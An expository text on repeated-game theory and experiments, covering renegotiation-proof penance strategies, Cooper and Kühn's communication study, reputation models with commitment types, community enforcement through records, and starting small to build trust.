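In 1989 Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and independently Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, proposed a test for equilibria that survive renegotiation. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there are no two histories such that both players expect strictly higher future payoffs after one than after the other. Bernheim and Ray call this property internal consistency. The idea is that if players regard a way of continuing as reasonable after one history, they can propose it after any other, and they will agree to it if both would be better off.

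Grim fails the test because both players expect $80 if nobody has defected and $44 if someone has. Punishing with two rounds of mutual defection is milder but fails for the same reason, since it leaves each player with $64.25 instead of $80 and both would prefer to skip it.

### Penance

A punishment can survive renegotiation if the player who imposes it benefits from it. In 1989 Eric van Damme showed that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperative equilibria of this kind. One works like the arrangement that Chassang and Takahashi found robust to small doubts about payoffs. If Ann defects alone, she must then cooperate for one round while Bob defects, and this requirement remains until she complies. Unlike in Chassang and Takahashi's arrangement, if both players defect when both should cooperate, they ignore it and keep cooperating.

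With the running payoffs, Ann's penance is worth 2 + 0.75 × 80 = $62 to her and 29 + 0.75 × 80 = $89 to Bob. Bob will not agree to cancel it, since cooperation would bring him only $80. The strategies are also subgame perfect, because nobody gains by departing from them once:

- Ann earns 29 + 0.75 × 62 = $75.50 if she defects while both are cooperating, compared with $80 if she doesn't.
- Ann earns 11 + 0.75 × 62 = $57.50 if she puts off her penance by a round, compared with $62 if she accepts it at once.
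- Bob earns $80 if he lets Ann off and cooperates during her penance, compared with $89 if he defects as planned.

The table sets this against the other equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Offender's total after a lone defection | Victim's total after a lone defection | Best total for both at another history | Weakly renegotiation-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | $44 | $44 | $80 each | No |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | $64.25 | $64.25 | $80 each | No |
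| Penance | $62 | $89 | None better for both | Yes |
| Always Defect | $44 | $44 | None better for both | Yes |

In general, penance deters defection if δ is at least g/(1 + ℓ), and the offender will accept it if δ is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ). With g = ℓ = 1, both thresholds are 0.5, so players who can renegotiate can cooperate at any δ at which players using Grim could. A larger sucker's loss makes penance harder to accept. In the severe version of Andres's game, ℓ/(1 + ℓ) is 0.89, so at δ = 0.75 an offender would rather defect forever than lose 8 in one round to restore cooperation.

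Penance also depends on players seeing each other's moves. Bob earns more from Ann's penance than from cooperation, so if her moves were hard to observe, he would have an incentive to falsely accuse her of defecting.

Permanent defection passes the weak test because Always Defect players expect $44 after every history, and the test only compares histories within the same equilibrium. Weak renegotiation-proofness therefore rules out some ways of sustaining cooperation but doesn't favour cooperation over defection. Farrell and Maskin also defined a stronger version, in which no continuation may be worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Always Defect fails this version with the payoffs in the running example, since penance gives each player $80.

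The strong version in effect assumes that players who can talk will always reach a better outcome. This is plausible when they have just met, but less so after a defection, when Bob has to decide whether to accept a new promise from someone who has just broken one. The theory treats the new promise as no less believable than the original.

### Threats, promises and rebukes

Cooper and Kühn designed an experiment in which renegotiation should destroy cooperation completely. They replaced the infinitely repeated game with a two-period one. In each period, two subjects chose a low, medium or high price (under neutral labels). If the game had ended after the first period, both choosing low would have been the only equilibrium. The second period's payoffs represented the value of future dealings. In that period, both choosing low, both choosing medium and both choosing high were equilibria, worth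 30, 90 and 120 points to each player, so subjects could use it to reward or punish first-period choices.

Suppose two players agree to choose high prices. One of them can cheat by choosing the medium price in the first period. The cheater's total depends on what both do next:

| First period | Second period | Player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose high | Both choose high | 60 + 120 = 180 |
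| Player cheats | Both choose low | 114 + 30 = 144 |
| Player cheats | Both choose medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Player cheats | Both choose high | 114 + 120 = 234 |

Only the threat of the low price in the second period is enough to deter cheating in the first. But if the players can talk between the periods, both would rather agree on the high price, whatever happened in the first. An arrangement like penance is impossible because every second-period equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs, so the victim cannot gain from the punishment. Theory therefore predicts that talk between the periods will eliminate collusion.

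The 346 subjects played up to twenty of these games with changing opponents. For the first ten they could not communicate, and by the tenth 86 per cent chose the low price in the first period. For the remaining games, Cooper and Kühn gave each group a different means of communication:

- One group still had none, and prices stayed low.
- One could send a proposal for first-period prices from a fixed menu. Collusion rose briefly and then disappeared.
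- One had a menu that also let them state what should happen in the second period if the first went as proposed, and what should happen if it did not. Collusion rose and fell here too, and by the last game 12 per cent chose the high price in the first period.
- One could chat freely before the first period. Use of the high price fell for several games and then recovered, reaching 72 per cent in the last one.
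- One could chat freely before both periods. Collusion was highest in this group and never declined.

#### What made agreements hold

Nearly all subjects who could chat reached an agreement, but whether they kept it depended on what else they had said. Among those who could chat only before the first period, receiving an explicit threat to respond to cheating with the low price made a subject 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Those who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat. Subjects who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely to cheat, but their promises had no clear effect on the recipients.

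The figures for senders may partly reflect the kind of people who make threats and promises. The figure for receiving a threat is better evidence of a causal effect, since subjects did not choose what their opponents wrote. Earnings also suggest that these messages had an effect. Subjects who had sent or received an explicit threat, or had promised to be trustworthy, earned about 28 points less on average by cheating on an agreement than by keeping it. The others earned about 24 points more by cheating.

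Threats were more common among pairs using the longer menu than among those who could chat, but 90 per cent of the menu threats called for the medium price, which is too mild a punishment to deter anyone. In free conversation, every explicit threat called for the low price. Experiments that restrict people to ready-made messages may therefore underestimate the effect of communication, even when the menu contains the right message.

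#### Renegotiation without collapse

Subjects who could talk between the periods often renegotiated. After one of them had cheated, at least one player proposed the high price for the second period in 89 per cent of cases, and both then chose it in 64 per cent of those. Talking also weakened punishment. In the last five games, 75 per cent of subjects who had been cheated chose the high price in the second period if they could talk between the periods, compared with 39 per cent if they could not. This made cheating more profitable, as the theory predicts, but subjects who could talk between the periods cheated less.

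Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that talking gave victims another way to punish. Victims told the cheater off in 73 per cent of cases, often with enthusiasm. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". A rebuke doesn't reduce the sender's profit, so unlike a low price, it gives neither player a reason to cancel it.

The evidence that fear of rebuke kept subjects honest is indirect. Of the 76 subjects in this group, 56 never received a rebuke, and they cheated on only 2 per cent of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49 per cent, and rebukes did not make them stop. Nobody can observe whether the 56 kept their agreements because they feared a rebuke or would have kept them anyway. Cooper and Kühn infer the fear partly from how readily these subjects rebuked others.

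Renegotiation neither raised nor lowered collusion when Cooper and Kühn limited messages to a fixed menu, which left no room for insults. Andersson and Wengström had found in 2010 that there was less cooperation with renegotiation in a similar experiment with limited messages. Cooper and Kühn warn that managers who regard a broken price agreement as part of business may be less sensitive to angry rebukes than students, and that a few more habitual cheaters could have been enough to change the result.

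## Reputation

A record of past behaviour, like a promise, changes what a partner expects. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish two uses of the word reputation in economics. The first describes an equilibrium, as when two Grim players keep up a reputation for cooperating until one of them defects. This description adds nothing to the analysis, because permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the same game.

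The other use changes the game. Suppose Ann thinks there is a small chance that Bob is a commitment type, someone who follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. Bob's reputation is the probability she assigns to this. If he is a normal player, who cares only about his payoffs, he may still copy the rule to keep that probability above zero. This can eliminate some of the original equilibria.

### A small chance of Tit-for-tat

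Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, wanted to explain why people cooperate in games with a known last round, where backward induction leads to defection throughout. Later writers call the four economists the "gang of four". In their model, Ann gives probability q to Bob being able to play only Tit-for-tat. Otherwise he is normal, and Ann certainly is. There is no discounting. With the running payoffs, the argument goes like this:

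1. If Bob ever makes a move that a Tit-for-tat player would not make, Ann learns that he is normal. Backward induction then applies, and both earn 0 from the next round on.
2. With n rounds left, Ann can cooperate until Bob defects and then defect for good. This earns her n against a Tit-for-tat player and at worst −1 against a normal Bob, so she can expect at least qn − 1. If she defected in the previous round, she must first win back a Tit-for-tat player, and the figure falls to q(n − 1) − 2.
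3. Ann does at least as well if a normal Bob copies Tit-for-tat as she does in equilibrium. A Tit-for-tat player's total never falls more than 3 below the partner's, so by copying it Bob can expect at least q(n − 1) − 5.
4. Suppose Ann has just cooperated and Bob is tempted to defect. Defecting earns him at most 2 in all, because it reveals him. Cooperating costs him at most 1 now and leaves him with at least q(n − 2) − 5 afterwards. He should therefore cooperate whenever n is greater than 2 + 8/q.

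If q is 10 per cent, this threshold is 82 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, even a normal Bob plays Tit-for-tat for at least the first 918. Both kinds of Bob behave alike in those rounds, so Ann learns nothing about which one she faces, but she has good reason to cooperate with either. Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. They add that their limits are loose, and that in one example players should defect only in the last round.

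Ann need not have any doubt about Bob. If she knows that he is normal, but he is not sure that she knows, he still gains by pretending, and she gains by acting as though he had fooled her. The same holds if she is merely unsure whether he knows that she knows. Cooperation survives unless Bob's normality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

The outcome depends heavily on the kind of doubt. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation and would not want to defect against a cooperator. Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but now there are also equilibria in which long cooperation never starts. A player who enjoys mutual cooperation still wants to defect against a defector, so imitating such a player helps only if the partner is expecting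 to cooperate too.

James Andreoni and John Miller tested the first model by telling some subjects that their partner might be a computer playing Tit-for-tat. Subjects cooperated more when the chance of this was 50% than when it was very small. Their paper, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concludes that the reputation model predicts behaviour well.

Step 1 of the argument fails when there is no last round, because two players who know each other to be normal can still cooperate. The belief threshold p* still applies. With g = ℓ = 1, a 10 per cent chance that Bob plays Tit-for-tat exceeds p* once δ is above about 0.91. Ann would then do better to cooperate first than to defect forever, so it is no longer an equilibrium for two normal players to always defect. Other equilibria with poor payoffs may survive.

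### One patient player and many short-lived partners

Reputation has its strongest effect when one player is long-lived and meets a new partner in every round. Mailath and Samuelson use the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort while each new customer chooses between a custom-made and a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| Firm's effort | Customer buys custom-made | Customer buys standard |
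|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm more in the current round, so in a single round the only equilibrium is low effort and the standard product, which gives the firm a payoff of 1. If the game repeats and customers see all past effort, a patient firm can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2 in some equilibrium.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is a commitment type, which always makes high effort, and suppose a normal firm copies that type. A customer who buys the standard product must think high effort is at most 50 per cent likely. If the firm then makes high effort, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the commitment type by the probability the customer gave to high effort, so the probability of the commitment type at least doubles. After six such purchases it has risen from 1 per cent to at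 least 64 per cent, and every later customer buys the custom-made product.

The copying firm therefore earns 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. Its discounted average is lowest when the six bad rounds come first, which gives 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. A normal firm can always choose to copy, so no equilibrium gives it less than that, which rules out all the equilibria with payoffs between 1 and 1.88. At δ = 0.75 the same calculation guarantees only 0.36, which is below 1 and so rules out no equilibria.

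Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general result. They assume that partners give some positive probability to a type that always plays the pure strategy to which the long-lived player would most like to commit. As δ approaches 1, the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least close to what this commitment would earn. The result still holds if partners think many other types are possible, including very strange ones.

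The partners must see the relevant behaviour. If customers first decide whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale, then customers who expect low effort never buy. The firm has no chance to prove them wrong, so an equilibrium with no sales survives.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is harder

Suppose Ann plays the prisoner's dilemma against a new partner each round. Each partner would defect even if sure that she would cooperate, so committing to cooperate would earn her −1 and committing to defect would earn her 0. Her best commitment is therefore to defect, but she can guarantee herself 0 without any reputation.

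A more useful commitment type would reward cooperation and punish defection, as Tit-for-tat players do. This rule has no effect on partners who leave after one round, so Ann needs a partner who expects to meet her again. Such a partner, however, may also fear things other than being punished for defecting.

Mailath and Samuelson show this with an example adapted from Klaus Schmidt. If Ann plays T, Bob's best reply is L, which gives each of them 10. If he replies with R instead, he gets 9 and Ann gets, say, −7. Bob thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Ann is normal, a 10 per cent chance that she always plays T, and a 10 per cent chance that she is an "enforcer". An enforcer plays T as long as Bob alternates between L and R. If he breaks this pattern, she switches permanently to a move that gives him at most 1.

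In one equilibrium Ann always plays T and Bob alternates, averaging about 9.5. Bob is certain to see T in every round, but he does not always play L, his best reply, because that would earn him 10 with probability 0.9 and at most 1 with probability 0.1, or at most 9.1 on average. Ann averages only 1.5, but if she stopped playing T she would reveal herself as normal and get 1 from then on.

Two remedies work if Ann is much more patient than Bob. One is noise in what Ann sees of Bob's moves. The noise sometimes triggers her punishments by accident, so Bob learns how she actually responds to each kind of signal. The other is a commitment type with a harsher rule, which Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas described in 1997. This type punishes Bob for one round, then offers an arrangement. Each time he fails to keep his side, she punishes him for one round longer than before, then offers it again.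 A patient Bob who thinks he may be facing this type eventually gives in.

By imitating this type, Ann can get almost the highest payoff that leaves Bob with his minmax value, which in normalised units is close to 1.5 a round for her and 0 for him. Reputation can therefore select an outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that outcome is the most lopsided of the efficient ones. Bob must also think from the start that Ann might be this rather peculiar type. Mailath and Samuelson consider such complicated types less natural than a firm that always makes an effort.

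### Two equally patient players

Ann and Bob have the same discount factor δ in most of the theory and in nearly all of the experiments, so neither can simply wait for the other to give in, and reputation has much less effect.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, study games of common interest, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton whose moves depend only on the partner's last few moves. For each move, the possible automata must include one that always makes it. If the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in pure strategies gives payoffs close to those of the best outcome.

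The proof starts from an equilibrium with a poor payoff. Ann could then play her part of the best outcome in every round. Bob would conclude that she was an automaton and try different moves to find out which kind. He would discover that she always plays the same move, and his best reply would give them both the most they can get. Bob can risk experimenting because the automata remember only recent moves. If some of them remembered every move, one wrong move might bring permanent punishment, and he might not risk it.

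Kreps and colleagues (the "gang of four") assume a small chance that a player uses Tit-for-tat and then derive Tit-for-tat, so their theorem assumes part of what it concludes. With this criticism in mind, Aumann and Sorin allow a wide range of automata and derive cooperation without favouring any of them. Their result does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, though, since each player there would most like to defect while the other cooperates, and so the two have different favourite outcomes.

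Common interest does not guarantee high payoffs once players can randomise. In *Lecture 5* of a university course, Pei (2023) presents an example that Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas published in 1997. Ann chooses T or B, and Bob chooses L or R. Both earn 1 if they choose T and L, and 0 otherwise. Bob thinks there is a small chance that Ann always plays T. Even this simple game has equilibria in which both earn almost nothing.

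In these equilibria Bob plays R for a long time, although he would earn 1 by playing L whenever Ann plays T. Meanwhile a normal Ann plays B every so often. If Bob is playing L when this happens, both earn 0 forever after. If he is playing R, the players go on to better payoffs. From Pei's formulas one can work out a case with δ = 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance that Ann is committed:

- Bob plays R for 138 rounds, after which they play T and L forever if Ann has never played B.
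- As Bob sees it, the chance of B in any of those rounds is only between 1 and 4 per cent. That is enough to keep him from L, because he would gain one round's payoff and risk all the later ones.
- Ann's reputation grows with each T, but slowly, since T was what Bob expected. She is indifferent between waiting for the reward and revealing herself sooner for a smaller one.
- Each of them averages 0.25, when they could have had 1.

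Pei notes that this equilibrium breaks down if the players can renegotiate, or if Bob also thinks Ann may be a type that randomises over all her moves. Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci showed in 2012 that it also fails if the players move one after the other. Once Ann has seen Bob play L, she will punish him only if punishing is worth nearly as much to her as going along. In this game whatever is good for her is good for him, so such a punishment would hardly hurt him.

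Chan's *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games* generalised the negative result. Ann may want to build a reputation by mimicking a commitment type, but Bob can foresee this and choose moves that make mimicking unpleasant for a normal player. As Pei states the theorem, if the commitment type is unlikely enough and the players are patient enough, a normal Ann can end up with almost any payoff that the folk theorem allows. The two exceptions both require that when Ann plays the committed move and Bob gives his best reply, she gets the highest payoff she could have without pushing him below his minmax value. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's dominant move is to defect, and Bob's best reply then leaves her with 0, while that highest payoff is 1.5. The game fits neither exception, so a small chance that Ann always defects or always cooperates rules out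 almost none of the folk theorem payoffs.

### Why reputations fade

Noise helps a patient player build a reputation against a long-lived partner, but it also erodes that reputation over time. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) showed that when others see a player's moves only through noisy public signals, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

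In a version of the firm example, customers see only a signal, which is good with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. If customers stayed unsure forever whether the firm was committed, they would have to expect a normal firm to behave just like a committed one, because any difference would eventually show in the signals. They would then buy the custom-made product regardless of the latest signals. A normal firm would realize this and stop making an effort, which contradicts what customers expected. So customers must eventually learn that a normal firm is normal.

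This does not conflict with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which concerns the firm's payoff as of round one. In the noisy game without commitment types, the only equilibrium outcome is low effort forever, which gives the firm a payoff of 1. If customers think the firm might be a committed type, a patient enough normal firm earns at least 1.75 in every equilibrium. In some of these equilibria the firm is almost sure to settle into low effort for good, but this happens so far in the future that it hardly affects the firm's discounted payoff, though it does affect the customers of that time.

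Mailath and Samuelson describe several ways in which reputations can last. Customers may see only the most recent rounds, as in a model by Qingmin Liu, where the firm repeatedly builds up a good reputation and then exploits it. Or new owners may take over the firm without customers knowing, so customers never become certain what kind of firm they face, and the firm always has a reason to demonstrate its quality.

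If players see each other's moves exactly, even a normal player can keep a reputation forever, because a single lapse would reveal that the player is normal. Reputations are therefore more likely to last between such players than between players who must guess at each other's moves.

### Strangers and records

In a town or a market, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Cooperation then depends on how other people respond.

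Kandori's punishment, in which anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, can sometimes sustain cooperation without any records. Suppose four people follow this rule. They meet in random pairs each round, see only their own partner's move and cannot recognise one another. If Ann defects in round one, she and her partner both defect in round two. They meet each other again in that round with probability 1/3, and otherwise all four are defecting by round three. With the running payoffs, Ann's total from defecting is 2 + 4δ/(3 − δ), or 3.33 at δ = 0.75, whereas cooperating gives her 4. The smallest δ that deters her is about 0.69, compared with 0.5 in a fixed pair.

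Ann's victim must also be willing to pass the defection on, even though cooperating would slow its spread. At δ = 0.75, a victim who cooperates with the next partner loses 1 immediately and gains only about 0.33 later, so defecting is better. In larger groups of very patient players, slowing the spread can be worth more than the immediate loss. Kandori dealt with this by assuming a large enough sucker's loss. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that the assumption is unnecessary if everyone sees the same random signal, which determines when the punishment stops.

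Commitment types threaten arrangements in which a single defector ends cooperation for everybody. If each person in a group of 100 independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that always defects, the group contains at least one such person with probability 63 per cent. Wolitzky (2022) argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that once a model allows for a few irrational people, communities have to aim their sanctions at individual offenders, which takes a lot of information and communication.

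#### What a record must contain

The simplest record shows what a person has done to previous partners. Suppose a bad record costs its owner K in future payoffs. Ann will cooperate with a partner in good standing if K is at least g. She is also supposed to defect against a partner with a bad record, or nobody would fear having one. But if her record shows only her own moves, defecting against an offender damages it as much as defecting against anyone else. She will punish only if the sucker's loss she avoids is at least as large as the damage, so ℓ must be at least K. Both conditions can hold only if

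g ≤ K ≤ ℓ.

With g = ℓ = 1, K would have to be exactly 1. The same difficulty made Tit-for-tat's punishments hard to believe in a fixed pair. In work published in 2020 and 2021, Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky studied such records in large populations where people make errors, join and leave. They found that records of a person's own moves can robustly support cooperation when ℓ is sufficiently larger than g, but not when g is larger. If the record also shows whom the person was facing, others can excuse a defection against an offender, and a much wider range of behaviour becomes possible.

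Online marketplaces keep records on large numbers of strangers, and Wolitzky describes two problems with these records. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other, and sellers often rated a buyer just after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. Buyers who feared retaliation had a reason not to leave bad ratings, and in 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers. People can also escape a bad record by opening a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that a community can discourage this by treating newcomers badly for a while, for instance by expecting them to cooperate with established members who sometimes defect, but this also harms newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

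Even a very small record can create incentives. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies a society in which young people meet older ones, no pair meets twice, and each person carries one bit, a clear name or a stigma. Some people are honest commitment types, who cooperate with anyone whose name is clear and defect against the stigmatised. Even so, a young person who judges each move by the worst opponent they could be facing always defects. The record gives an incentive to cooperate only to those willing to act on the chance of meeting someone who will respond to it.

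#### Strangers in the laboratory

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people cooperate with changing partners. In 2009, John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared fixed pairs with groups in which subjects met a randomly chosen member each round. Cooperation grew with experience in the fixed pairs but did not become the norm in the groups, even when subjects received some information about their current partner's past actions.

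In the same year, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found more cooperation in groups of four with a 95 per cent chance of another round. Subjects cooperated often even when they were anonymous and saw only their own partner's moves. They cooperated more when everyone could see each identified person's record, or when they could pay to punish a partner directly. Seeing the group's moves without knowing who had made them did not increase cooperation much. Camera and Casari also found that subjects disliked punishing everyone indefinitely, as Kandori's rule requires, and preferred to punish only the offender.

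The smaller groups probably explain part of the difference, since a defection hurts the defector sooner in a group of four than in a group of fourteen. The effect of identified records fits Wolitzky's view that communities need to know whom to punish. Camera and Casari's subjects also risked less in each encounter, because one bad meeting matters less over a longer horizon.

### When reputation narrows the set of outcomes

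Reputation eliminates equilibria most reliably when a patient player faces a series of short-lived partners who can see what the player does. This holds whatever other types the partners consider possible. Examples are a firm with many customers and the chain store described earlier, where a small chance that the store always fights is enough to keep competitors out.

When both players are long-lived, the result depends on which types they think possible. Cooperation is almost unavoidable in a long finite game if a player might be a type who plays tit-for-tat, but one side gets most of the gains if the possible type is one who punishes more and more harshly. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed that, with a suitably chosen type of small probability, a long finite game can have equilibria close to any payoffs above the minmax values. Without such types, the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma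 has only one equilibrium outcome. Reputation therefore adds outcomes to that game, unless something outside the model settles which types the players think possible.

This dependence remains even when the types are very unlikely. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models a central player who bargains with two others, where each of the three has some probability (its reputation) of being stubbornly committed to a demand. As the three reputations shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, their ratios still determine who concedes at the start. The central player concedes if the ratio of the strongest bargainer's reputation to the central player's is larger than the ratio of the central player's to the weakest bargainer's. Otherwise, the weakest bargainer concedes.

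In the laboratory, the probability of meeting a conditional cooperator is not small. In the session with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, an estimated 61 per cent of subjects played Tit-for-tat or Grim, well above the threshold p* = 1/3. A subject who knew this would cooperate first without needing to build a reputation, but subjects in that session had no record of a new partner's past play.

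## Trust and gradual cooperation

A player with no record of a partner's past play has to act on a guess. Ann's trust in Bob can be defined as the probability she assigns to him being a conditional cooperator, someone who plays Grim or Tit-for-tat. She should start by cooperating if her trust is above the belief threshold p*, which is 1/3 in the running example.

| Ann's trust | Expected total from Grim | Expected total from Always Defect |
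|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $48.50 | $49.40 |
| 0.4 | $53.00 | $51.20 |

At a trust of 0.3, Ann does 90 cents better by defecting, and at 0.4 she does $1.80 better by cooperating. Those margins are small, but if Ann and Bob both have a trust of 0.4, they cooperate from the start and earn $80 each, while if both have a trust of 0.3, they earn $44 each.

### Why distrust lasts

Whether Bob cooperates depends partly on how much he trusts Ann. Suppose everyone knows that 60% of people are willing to play Grim against another Grim player and that the rest always defect. If the willing players expect each other to cooperate, trust is 0.6 and they cooperate. If they expect each other to defect, trust is 0 and they defect. Both outcomes are therefore possible even when everyone knows what people prefer. Distrust is unavoidable only when fewer than a third of people are willing to cooperate.

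Experience corrects too much trust more easily than too little, because when everyone defects, no one finds out who would have returned cooperation. If everyone's trust is 0.6 but only one person in five is a conditional cooperator, those who cooperate first lose $9 in most of their meetings and soon become more cautious.

To escape mutual defection, a player has to cooperate even though they expect a higher payoff from defecting. They are more likely to do so if they would lose less when the other player defects.

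### Starting small

Suppose Ann's trust in Bob is 0.2, and they play round one for half the usual stakes and later rounds for full stakes. In round one, mutual cooperation pays $15.50, mutual defection pays $11, a lone defector gets $20 and a lone cooperator gets $6.50. In normalised units, Ann can expect 0.2 × 3.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3 from Grim and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from Always Defect, so she cooperates. If they play round one for a fraction s of the full stakes, she needs trust of at least s/3 to cooperate, so with trust of 0.2 she will cooperate for any s up to 0.6.

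The small round must also separate the two kinds of partner. Suppose an untrustworthy Bob is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.2. If he defects in round one, he gets 2s and nothing more. If he cooperates first and defects in round two, he gets s now and 2 later, which is worth 0.4 to him today. He defects at once only if s is at least 0.4. With a smaller s he would cooperate in round one and Ann would learn nothing. Her trust would stay at 0.2, and she would not go on to full stakes. The stakes in round one must be between 40 and 60 per cent of the full stakes.

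A more patient cheat is harder to expose. If Bob's discount factor is 0.4, he will wait to cheat unless the current stakes are at least 80 per cent of the next round's, and Ann will not risk 80 per cent of the full stakes in round one. Adding steps solves this problem, because if the stakes rise from 51 per cent to 64, 80 and then 100, Bob has no reason to wait and Ann is just willing to begin.

In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) study this trade-off with a principal who sets the stakes in each period and an agent who privately knows how much a betrayal would be worth. If the principal raises the stakes quickly, bad agents wait for a bigger prize. The principal can also change the plan along the way. Assuming that the principal can always steer play to a better equilibrium, Hua and Watson find that as the periods become very short, all equilibria with any trust converge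 to one path, in which the stakes start low and rise gradually to their maximum. For some payoffs there is also an equilibrium with no trust, which they need a further argument to rule out.

Joel Watson showed in 1999 and 2002 that starting small can make lasting cooperation possible between two good partners, however pessimistic they are at first. In the 2002 paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the best equilibria separate good and bad partners quickly. The 1999 paper imposes a strong requirement that partners never want to renegotiate, which leads to a different path. In 1996, Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray gave another reason for starting small. In their model, people can leave a partner at any time and find a new one who knows nothing of their past. A low level of cooperation at the start of each relationship weeds out short-sighted partners and punishes cheats, who have to repeat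 this less rewarding stage with every new partner.

#### The cost of delay

Good partners who start small give up some early gains. The table gives expected totals, in normalised units, for the example with the impatient Bob. Bob's figures are averages over the two kinds of Bob.

| Ann's trust | Ann, full stakes throughout | Bob, full stakes throughout | Ann, half stakes in round one | Bob, half stakes in round one |
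|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

At a trust of 0.2, full stakes lead to mutual defection, so both players gain from starting small. At 0.4, Ann would risk full stakes if she had to, but she prefers to start small. Bob loses more from starting small than she gains. At 0.6, starting small makes both of them worse off.

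Smaller steps also take time and effort to arrange. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters*, an online essay, describes two partners who each plan to put a million dollars into a project and do it $10 at a time, so that neither can run off with much. The essay suggests that transaction costs are why contractors usually ask for half the money up front instead of many small instalments.

### When gradual trust helps

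Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested whether people do better when they can build trust in steps. In each round, a sender chose how much to trust a receiver, who then returned the trust or defaulted. With the baseline payoffs, no trust gave the sender 24 points. High trust gave the sender 56 if the receiver returned it and 0 if not, while low trust gave 32 if returned and 20 if not. Senders could choose no, low, medium or high trust in the gradual game, but only no trust or high trust in the all-or-nothing game.

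The experiment had 684 students. Senders had a discount factor of 0.75. Receivers had a discount factor of 0.5, low enough that a receiver who cared only about money would always default on medium or high trust. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and everyone knew this.

The sender's threshold works like p*. Refusing to trust is worth 24/0.25 = 96. If μ is the probability of a trustworthy receiver, starting with high trust is worth 224μ + 72(1 − μ), because a sender whose receiver defaults can still earn 24 in every later round. The two are equal at μ = 15.8 per cent. The computer accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that, so high trust is the better choice if at least 3.8 per cent of the human receivers are trustworthy too.

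Kartal and colleagues raised this figure by increasing senders' losses from default, then by making returned trust less rewarding, and finally by also making three of every eight receivers computers that always defaulted. The last two columns show the share of the joint gain from full cooperation that players achieved after their first ten supergames.

| Version | Trustworthy human receivers needed for high trust to pay | Gain in the gradual game | Gain in the all-or-nothing game |
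|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 33% | 46% |
| Costlier default | 15.0% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller reward for trust | 23.8% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller reward, and computers that default | 41.7% | 13% | 1% |

Being able to build trust gradually helped only in the last version, where few senders would risk high trust. It did harm in the baseline, because most senders were willing to trust fully when that was the only way to trust. The differences in the two versions in between could easily be due to chance.

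Senders in the gradual game behaved much as the theory predicts. The largest group started with low trust, raised it as receivers reciprocated, and earned more than other senders. The theory also predicts that senders always benefit from having more options, but the benefit was clear only in the last version. One reason may be that receivers were more trustworthy in the all-or-nothing game.

Gradualism fails in this model when trust is very low. In Watson's model it works however low trust is, because partners can make the first stakes as small as they like, whereas a sender here loses 4 points to a default even when extending the lowest level of trust. Kartal and colleagues think their results are relevant to microcredit, where lenders begin with very small loans and increase them as borrowers repay. If most borrowers are reliable, starting small may cost them more than it saves the lender,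 and Kartal and colleagues suggest that non-profit lenders test different schedules.

### Different tastes for cooperation

Some people return cooperation even when defecting would earn them more. Their presence makes trust worthwhile in games where purely selfish players would never cooperate.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma played exactly twice and varied how a fixed total stake was split between the rounds. In their model, players differ in how confident they must be that a partner will cooperate before they want to cooperate too. Cooperating in the first round makes a partner more optimistic about the second, so players have more reason to do it when the second round's stakes are larger. But a large second round also tempts people to cooperate first and then exploit their partner's trust, and it leaves less money at stake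 in the first round, when cooperation is most common. Total earnings were highest when the second round's stakes were one and a half to two times the first's.

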